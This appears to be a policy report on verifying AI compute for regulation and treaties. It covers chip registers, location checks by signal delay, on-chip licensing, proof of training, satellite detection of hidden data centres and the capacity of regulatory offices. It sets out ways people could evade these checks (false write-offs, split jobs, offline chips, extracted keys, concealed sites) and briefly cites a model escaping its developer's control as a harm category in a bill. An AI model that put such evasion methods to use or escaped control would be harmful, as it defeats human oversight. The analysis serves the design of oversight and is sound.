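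A database with 20 million entries is cheap. Most of the cost is in sending inspectors to check it, but they do not have to count every chip. If 1% of a site's declared chips are missing, an inspector who checks for 300 randomly chosen chips from the declared list has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

The main weakness is false paperwork. A smuggler can copy a serial number onto another chip. Engineers have suggested identifying chips by microscopic manufacturing differences that are very hard to copy, but Ansari notes that this needs more research. An owner can also report working chips as broken. If a company with as many chips as OpenAI had at the end of 2025 falsely wrote off 2% of them, it would hide about 35,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days. Requiring owners to hand in dead chips would make this much harder.

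### Customer checks by cloud companies

A register of owners does not show who is renting the chips. Officials depend on cloud companies for that information, and the companies' billing records already contain the type of chip, the hours used and how the chips were connected. Under identity checks like those banks run on new customers, a cloud company would also find out who ultimately owns the customer's business and what it wants the compute for. The American rental rule of November 2026 already relies on such checks, because a data centre has to know whether its customer has a Chinese parent company.

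Safeguards against chip smuggling also create work for honest customers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a hub in Malaysia. The executive supports more safeguards but complains that customers who had already passed background checks now face "an entirely new layer of compliance".

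Cloud companies could also add up each customer's chip-hours and send a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without reading the customer's code or data. A customer can defeat this by splitting the work. Ansari cites an analysis by the research institute RAND of the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Its developers could have disguised the run as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. If they had spread the jobs over several cloud companies, only an office that received all the companies' records could have added them up.

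Software can help pick out suspicious jobs. In one set of experiments, classifiers using data on power use, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Even at that accuracy, most flags would be wrong if only a small share of jobs were AI training. Suppose 100 of a cloud company's 10,000 jobs are AI training, and the classifier misclassifies 5% of training jobs and 5% of other jobs. It will flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so only about one flag in six will be correct. Nobody has systematically tested how well the classifiers work when customers try to evade them. A company that runs undeclared chips in its own building avoids all of these checks.

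### Measuring distance with a signal

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. A computer can use this limit to check where a chip is. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Then

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

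A server can check how near a chip is by sending it a new number each time and timing the reply. If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because light could not travel farther and return in that time. The chip is probably much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables seldom run straight. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number changes. Someone cheating can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. The check can therefore prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far from one. For example, Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, and light needs 30 milliseconds to go there and back, so a chip that answers a Singapore server in 5 milliseconds is not in Beijing.

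The method is cheap. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres. The check also doesn't identify the user, so a chip in an approved Malaysian data centre would pass even while a Chinese company used it over the internet.

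An attacker who extracted a chip's secret key could put it in a device near the landmark server, and the device would answer for a chip thousands of kilometres away. If every chip has its own key, the attacker would have to repeat this for each chip. A smuggler could more easily keep the chip offline so that it never answers. Officials would then know that the chip was missing but not where it was. A location rule therefore has to specify what happens when a chip stops replying, such as a visit within a fixed number of days and no further sales to the owner until somebody finds the chip.

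### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as optional software that customers would install themselves to watch for overheating and faults. By May 2026 it was generally available and free. The software sends readings from each chip to Nvidia but cannot change how the chip works. It can also check for tampering with a chip's firmware, its built-in control software. The chip signs a description of its own state, and an Nvidia server compares this with the expected state. Nvidia supports this signed check only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200 belong to the older Hopper generation, so the check does not work on the chips that American officials now license for China.

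On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. They would use it to prove the identity and location of their chips when American officials audit them. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location partly from signal delay. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or what will happen to companies that refuse.

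The tool covers just over 100,000 chips. Even if each were as powerful as three H100s, together they would provide only about 2% of the computing power Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Smugglers will not install the tool voluntarily. It will help most if Nvidia refuses further orders from any company whose chips stop reporting, because these companies need a steady supply of new chips to compete.

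The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and it cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The act is not yet law, but it has a good chance of becoming law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

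The Chip Security Act's effect will depend on which checks it accepts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept periodic audits at the buyer's site, certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips, or signal-based location checks, and it leaves room for other methods. If the final law keeps these options, a chip maker could comply without building any tracking into its chips.

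The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia put nothing in writing, but Foster's account is believable because engineers have already shown that the method works on H100s and Nvidia announced its own requirement less than three weeks later.

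The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a different objection, that attackers could exploit any location feature built into American chips. Every added feature carries some risk, but one that only signs a number gives an attacker little to exploit. The objection is much stronger against features that can switch a chip off.

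### Chips that need a licence to run

Offline licensing is a feature of that kind. A government would sign a file that permits a particular chip to do a set amount of calculation. The owner would load the file onto the chip, which needs no internet connection. The chip would check the signature and subtract from the allowance as it worked. In a version RAND studied, a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its normal speed. A smuggled chip would be useful only until its allowance ran out.

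Some parts of a licensing system for AI chips already exist. The H100 has keys fused into it at the factory and accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. But nobody has yet built a licensing system that can withstand a determined owner. A flaw in the firmware could let owners bypass the licence on every chip of the same model, and anyone who stole the government's signing key could license as many chips as they liked.

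One design would protect the system better by spreading about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each able to disable a piece of essential logic. Each circuit would use up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects the real share would be higher, because each circuit would also need protection against attackers who disturb the chip's voltage to cause errors or work out its secrets from changes in its power use.

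Politics may be a bigger obstacle to remote disabling than engineering. A country that buys licensed chips gives whoever signs the licences the power to shut down its data centres. Ansari rates remote disabling as speculative for this reason. Several governments could share the power so that none could use it alone, but nobody has worked out in detail how.

### Counting operations inside the chip

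The H100 already records its own operations, data transfers and power use. Engineers designed these counters to find faults, and an owner who controls the firmware may be able to tamper with them. A regulator could therefore rely on them only if it trusts the cloud company.

A stronger proposal, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), seals the AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. If somebody opens the enclosure, this processor erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip. There is no working prototype, and nobody knows how much the second processor would slow the chip down. FlexHEG's designers expect strong physical security to take several years to develop.

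Even a perfect meter shows only how much computation a chip has done, which can be the same for a climate simulation and a training run. To calculate the total for a training run, a regulator also has to know which chips worked on it together.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such features, and that chips with them would take another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The compute needed for a given capability is also falling. If it kept falling sixfold a year until mid-2032, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would need about 5 × 10^21, which two H100s could do in 90 days. The trend may well slow before then, but a regulator should not rely on these features to contain models that developers can already train.

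Chips with the feature might spread faster than the estimate implies. If sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips without it will make up only about 16% of total computing power two years after it appears in every new chip. But those older chips would include most of the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies have already bought.

How secure the features must be depends on who might attack them. Ansari expects ordinary companies to look for flaws in the software, while better-funded groups might attack individual chips with laboratory equipment. A government could take a chip apart completely or, most seriously, have someone plant a weakness at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run. Ansari thinks the features only have to make cheating more expensive for companies than complying, and leave evidence of tampering that inspectors can find later,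 which is also how nuclear inspection works.

Part of this argument is that breaking into chips one at a time is impractical on a large scale. That is reassuring while a dangerous training run needs 32,000 chips, but if the number needed fell sixteenfold a year, 125 would be enough after two years. A government laboratory could plausibly break into that many.

### Proving what a company trained

Proof of training would let a developer show that its chips did what it reported. In a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, as Ansari describes it, firmware on each chip would save a snapshot of the model's weights from time to time and compute a short fingerprint of it, called a hash. The developer would hand over a transcript of the training run listing the data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would take the logs from a random sample of chips and check that each fingerprint matched a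 set of weights in the transcript. They would then repeat parts of the training to confirm that they lead from one set of weights to the next.

Inspectors could afford to repeat a small part of a training run. They would need about 320 H100s, worth some $8 million, for 90 days to rerun 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run. The developer would not want to send its data and weights to a foreign government, so Shavit suggests using a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Cryptographic methods would prove the same thing without revealing any data, but they need far too much computation for models of this size.

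Inspectors can check a small sample of chips if the secret run is large. Suppose a company with 1.7 million H100s uses 32,000 of them for a run it has not declared. Inspectors who check 160 chips at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one used in the run. If better algorithms cut the number needed for the secret run to 890, inspectors would have to check about 5,700 chips for the same chance.

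Proof of training is still at the research stage, and Shavit says that a secure and efficient protocol has yet to be developed. The logs would be worthless if the company could alter the firmware that writes them, so proof of training needs much of the same chip security as licensing and metering. It also applies only to chips that inspectors know about.

### Three tasks, and the one that fails first

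Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever there are enough chips to break an agreement, somebody must be monitoring them. They divide the work into three tasks: preventing chips from escaping monitoring, preventing uncontrolled acquisition of new chips, and detecting hidden capacity. In the eight proposals for international agreements they reviewed, most attention had gone to preventing escape.

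Preventing escape means ensuring that monitored chips do not break the rules. Inspectors would have access to the data centre, cameras would record the hardware, and instruments would measure power use and network traffic. If doubts remained, the inspectors could have the power cut off. These measures do not require a large site. A lower threshold brings more sites into the system and raises the cost, but inspectors can still monitor each chip.

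To prevent anyone from acquiring chips without oversight, officials would follow every new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre, and close any factory they could not track. Only a few companies make the chipmaking machines, memory and packaging, so in the worst case governments could stop production altogether. A secret chip factory might one day become feasible if a violation needed only a few simple chips, but it would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

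Detecting hidden capacity is harder because inspectors do not know that the chips are there. A smaller data centre has fewer staff, uses less power and resembles more ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect this task to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. If every new chip were tracked, inspectors would only have to search for chips sold before tracking began.

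Their analysis assumes that governments carry out each measure properly and leaves out legal and commercial obstacles. It covers only specialised AI chips, not gaming graphics cards.

### What inspectors can see from outside

Almost all the electricity that a data centre uses turns into heat, so its cooling equipment can reveal it. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings.

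A data centre with 1,000 H100s draws about 1 megawatt and can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel or hospital. One with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but those pictures also show only the outside, and a government can keep aircraft out of its airspace.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection mostly works at 10,000 H100-equivalents and becomes much less reliable below that. The figure rests on one open-source study, in which Joshua Clymer trained software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The study shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but the four misses are weak evidence of how small a site a better method could find. Intelligence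 agencies may already be able to detect smaller sites.

The limit also depends on electrical power rather than computing speed. If new chips do twice as much calculation per watt, a 10-megawatt site will hold 20,000 H100-equivalents and look the same from above.

Electricity records are useful for finding data centres when a power company cooperates, because a data centre uses nearly the same amount of electricity day and night. But so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and many factories. There are probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is few enough to visit. There are between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and the United States alone has millions of commercial customers of about that size.

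All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. A government could generate its own power, build underground or put the chips inside a factory that already needs large cooling towers. Sound and vibration sensors can help confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be close to it. Monitoring internet traffic is unlikely to help, because the chips in a training cluster exchange most of their data inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

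### What a hidden site could train

At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s do 4 × 10^18 operations per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes 25 million seconds, or about nine and a half months. The table gives the times for other sites and runs.

| H100s | Approximate power | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
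| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

These times would be fairly reassuring if dangerous models always needed 10^26 FLOP or more, because a site small enough to escape satellites would need most of a year for one training run, and whistleblowers or spies might expose it before it finished. But Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. A site with 10,000 H100s could train a model that needs 3 × 10^25 FLOP in about three months. A site with 1,000 H100s, which satellites would probably miss, could train one that needs 10^25 FLOP in less than ten months.

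A hidden site would still be at a serious disadvantage. The leading developers use most of their research compute for experiments, and a site with 10,000 H100s would have about 0.6% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Its operators would have little compute for finding new methods and would have to copy or steal them, so they would be more likely to reproduce a known capability than to reach a new one first. But if an agreement held everyone else back, even a slow secret project could eventually take the lead.

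As the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls, a hidden site can be smaller and harder to find. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s do about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, then in about 23 months the same chips could train a model as capable as Astra in a 90-day run. If it falls sixteenfold a year, they could do so in 15 months. A treaty that depends on finding every cluster able to train such a model would then have to find sites that satellites can barely detect, and soon afterwards smaller ones. One proposed treaty would monitor groups of as few as 16 H100s, which no satellite could detect.

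People may notice data centres that satellites miss. A site with 10,000 H100s costs about $250 million for the chips alone and needs builders, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would reward whistleblowers who report illegal chip exports (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Rewards would help less with finding a single container of chips, because a few trusted people could run it.

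Governments can also limit how many chips they will have to search for by starting a register before there is an agreement to enforce. At recent growth rates, the world's stock of AI compute more than doubles every year, so starting the register a year later would leave more than twice as much computing power to trace.

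## Building the offices, staff and legal powers

A chip register needs people to maintain it, visit the data centres it lists and act on discrepancies. Supporters of early measures argue that modest compute rules will create offices able to do this, so that stronger rules or a treaty can build on offices that already work. The United States has had broad controls on AI chips for four years, and governments have tried several kinds of reporting duty, so there is now some evidence for judging this argument.

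An office can have some parts of this capacity and lack others. It needs legal power to demand data, and power to act on the data by fining a developer or stopping a model. Its staff must be able to judge whether a developer's figures are plausible and to protect those figures from spies. Officials need records of chips and training runs from earlier years to notice changes. Inspectors need practice in real data centres and, if there is to be a treaty, experience of working with foreign counterparts.

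Some of these parts take much longer to build than others. A legislature can grant a power in one vote, but training inspectors takes years, and officials cannot later collect records that nobody kept.

### Export officials and AI testers in the United States

BIS, which licenses chip exports, has more power over chips than any other American office. It can also fine exporters and help prosecutors bring criminal cases. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024. But about 60% of the increase in its funding came in 2022 and 2023, and BIS used that money mainly to enforce controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and to set up an office for the security of technology supply chains. The bureau seems to have grown more because of the war than because of the first chip rule.

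BIS has $235 million for fiscal year 2026 and has requested $450 million for 2027 (Torres 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). The request includes 290 more enforcement agents and 38 specialised engineers (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*). In July, Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress that enforcement staff had more cases than they could handle (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He wanted to increase enforcement positions from 299 to 669 and enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65.

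The shortage of export control officers overseas matters for the chip rental rule of November 2026. The Heritage Foundation's earlier analysis, *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*, found that one officer was responsible for all of South-East Asia and Australia. That region includes four of the five countries where the new rule requires licences for all advanced chips.

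Licensing has slowed too. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the average licence took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. She also wrote that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign companies, since October 2025, whereas it added 465 entries in 2023. Warren opposes the administration, but *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story in Transport Topics, also reports that the bureau processed about 25% fewer licences and had nearly 20% staff turnover. Kessler points to fines, which rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Both accounts can be true, since a few large settlements can raise the total while routine work piles up.

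The government's main office for testing AI models is in another part of the Commerce Department, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The administration renamed the office from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the office's official tasks, which consist of voluntary agreements, guidelines and evaluations and include no power to demand data. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the office test models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

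The gap between power and expertise mattered in 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but that the results had little influence. The decision resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

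The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed one, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. His successor resigned within months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some observers hope this will bring the centre influence and money, while critics fear the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the industry.

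Congress gives the centre up to $10 million a year, and a loan from a federal technology fund raised that to about $15 million for fiscal year 2026. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for compute. IFP thinks the centre needs $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. By IFP's method, about $6 million of that would pay for compute. If the centre ran no other tests, it could use this money to repeat 1% of each of six training runs of 10^26 FLOP at early 2024 prices. Proof of training requires this kind of check.

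The administration has requested $27 million for 2027. In June a House committee approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

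### The British and European offices

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no regulatory powers either, but it is much larger. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, while ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. The two comparisons are consistent if Transformer counted the loan as part of CAISI's funding, and they imply a budget for AISI of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

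Developers give the institute access because of its skill. When OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety testing of their 2026 models, they listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. The institute also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director came from the country's communications intelligence agency, which should help it protect secrets. But it cannot demand access, so a developer that no longer wanted its help could stop cooperating.

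The European Commission's AI Office is the best evidence that a modest rule can build capacity. Developers of the most advanced models had to meet their duties under the AI Act from August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Commission used that year to receive notifications, hold technical talks with developers and prepare its staff and procedures for enforcement. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, impose fines and have a model withdrawn. It still prefers to start with talks, so no determined developer has yet tested these powers. The office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts and receive whistleblower reports through a secure channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

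Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the office had more than 140 staff in 2026, but only a little over 40 in its safety unit. Forkast, a trade news site, says new hires will bring its staff to about 165. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. With that many models, 40 people would have about four each and 160 would have about one.

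Recruiting staff will be hard. The British institute began with £100 million, more than twice the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, and at least two of the office's staff moved there in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

### What the four offices lack

The table rates each office on what it can do now. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well an office protects secrets, so the secrecy ratings rely on indirect signs.

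| Part of capacity | BIS | CAISSI | EU AI Office | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to demand data | Partial: exporters and licence holders | None | Strong | None |
| Power to act | Strong over exports | None | Strong, but little used | None |
| Staff who understand AI models | Weak | Skilled but very few | Partial: about 40 in safety | Strong |
| Protection of secrets | Partial: confidentiality law, but old computer systems | Unclear: its evaluations are unclassified | Unclear | Probably good |
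| Records of chips and training runs | Partial: exported chips only | None | Partial: training runs only | None |
| Data-centre inspectors | Partial: they look for diverted chips | None | Little or none | None |
| Foreign counterparts | Partial: export-control partners | Partial: UK AISI | Partial: regulators in EU states | Partial: CAISSI |

No office has both chip records and training records, so none can check one against the other. BIS inspectors can check whether a chip is where its buyer said it would be, but they have no experience of working out what a data centre is computing. Forkast lists inspections of developers' premises among the AI Office's tools, but the Commission's own summary of its powers does not mention them.

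The United States could fill several of these gaps without creating a new agency. CAISI's testers could advise BIS before it blocks a model, and a law could require developers to report training runs to both offices. This would cost little, but it would not help if political advisers kept ignoring the tests.

### Evaluators and auditors at the companies

A few private evaluators may now see more of a frontier developer's work than any government does. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI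 can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements do not yet amount to a compute audit. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor its figures on how it divides its research compute. This would be an important start, but it would cover only one company, which could change the terms. OpenAI's assessors will see compute records only if OpenAI agrees to include them. Evaluators are also learning how these companies work, but a government would benefit from that experience only if it hired them or commissioned their reports.

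In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies have since agreed to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

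None of the accord's commitments listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) mentions compute, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. The companies could make the accord much more useful by adding a compute log to their January standards, since an auditor who already has access to a company could check the log at little extra cost.

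### Powers in the proposed American laws

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require outside evaluation by licensed evaluators who meet set standards. An earlier discussion draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST to run the licensing and authorised $100 million for it, according to Transformer. Companies would have had to employ a licensed auditor but would not have had to follow the auditor's advice.

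Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, also requires evaluators but lets them certify themselves. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

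The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Commerce would have to prove its case in a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The department would therefore need its own experts to show that a model was about to cause a catastrophe, when they might have had it for only a few days. An office with CAISSI's present budget could hardly do that.

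Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53. Anthropic's draft would also never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. This is a serious problem for the argument that modest rules lead to stronger ones, because if the office found that the audits were too weak, only Congress could tighten them. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic has promised to revise the wording on state laws.

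The draft is also much weaker than what Anthropic asked for in June, when it wanted governments to be able to block dangerous models and impose fines tied to global revenue, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Amodei's November 2026 outline is closer to that position. He proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

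Amodei's proposals would require better compute records than any American office has. The power to block training would depend on advance reports, because an official cannot stop a training run without knowing about it before it ends. The waiting period would depend on records of all of a company's computing.

### What nuclear inspectors had before their treaties

Nuclear safeguards are the best precedent for starting small. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, thirteen years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. Its first safeguards rules, in 1961, covered only reactors with less than 100 megawatts of thermal power, and its inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a research reactor in Norway. The United States had required inspections when it supplied reactors and fuel to other countries, and during the 1960s it began handing those inspections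 over to the agency. By 1970, when the treaty obliged its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, the agency already had inspectors and accounting methods.

But experience at declared sites did not prepare the agency to find hidden ones. Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspections, yet after the Gulf War in 1991 inspectors discovered that it had a large secret weapons programme, partly in the same complex they had been visiting. The agency's board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information, wider access and more freedom to take environmental samples that can reveal undeclared work. Each country decides whether to accept the protocol, and more than 140 have. An AI inspectorate that spends its early years auditing cooperative companies could be just as unprepared to find hidden sites.

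AI inspectors would also have less time to correct a gap in their powers. The IAEA has for decades treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, but the compute needed for a dangerous model could fall by a factor of thousands in six years, the time between the discovery in Iraq and the Additional Protocol. An AI inspectorate would therefore need authority to search for undeclared sites from the beginning.

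Monitoring can also begin without a treaty in force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never taken effect, because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Its monitoring network still operates, with about 300 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories in place, and it detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. An international group of scientists formed in 1976 prepared for this monitoring by running trial exchanges of earthquake data in 1984 and 1991.

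On-site inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot begin until it takes effect, so its inspectors have practised in exercises, such as those in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Joint exercises in a volunteer's data centre could similarly give future inspectors some of the practice they now lack. Governments could also start comparing chip sales, satellite images and electricity data before they agree to let each other into data centres.

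### How capacity gets lost or misdirected

American compute offices have been far less durable than the nuclear agencies. BIS had run a pilot survey of AI developers when President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind it. BIS announced worldwide chip limits in January 2025 but never enforced them. In November 2025 it suspended for a year a rule extending its blacklist to companies partly owned by those already on it. While rules like these go unenforced, officials get little practice in applying them.

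The European office had legal backing, a fixed date when its powers would begin and a year to prepare, while the American reporting rule depended on one president's order. This difference probably mattered more than how strict the rules were. Modest rules can build capacity if a legislature gives the office a lasting mandate and funds it.

Public offices also depend on the companies they oversee. IFP describes a large gap between what the industry and the government know about frontier AI, because companies keep much of that knowledge secret from competitors. The agency that protects American infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. Offices have to hire people who learned the work at AI companies, such as Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, who once led model alignment at OpenAI. But the removal of CAISI's director in April suggests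 that ties to a former employer can make an official politically vulnerable.

BIS is a poor fit for inspections that China would have to accept. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that new BIS agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That makes sense for an office that catches smugglers, but a treaty inspector who finds no violations has done useful work without bringing in any money. The inspector must also be willing to report that a rival is complying. CAISI has a similar difficulty, since its official tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

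BIS has some experience of inspection by consent. Under a 2004 understanding, its officers can visit Chinese buyers of controlled goods, and China's commerce ministry arranges the visits. These visits show that China will sometimes admit American officials when trade depends on it. But the officers are checking whether a buyer has kept the goods and used them as promised, and their findings can lead to new restrictions. If the United States wanted inspectors whom China might allow into its data centres, it would do better to train them in a separate office that has no part in export cases and receives chip records from BIS.

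## Carrying national measures into a binding agreement

Inspectors can check only what governments have agreed to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out detailed terms in a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, perhaps for decades. They call their numbers guesses and admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. Governments would have to settle most of the same questions even for a much milder agreement.

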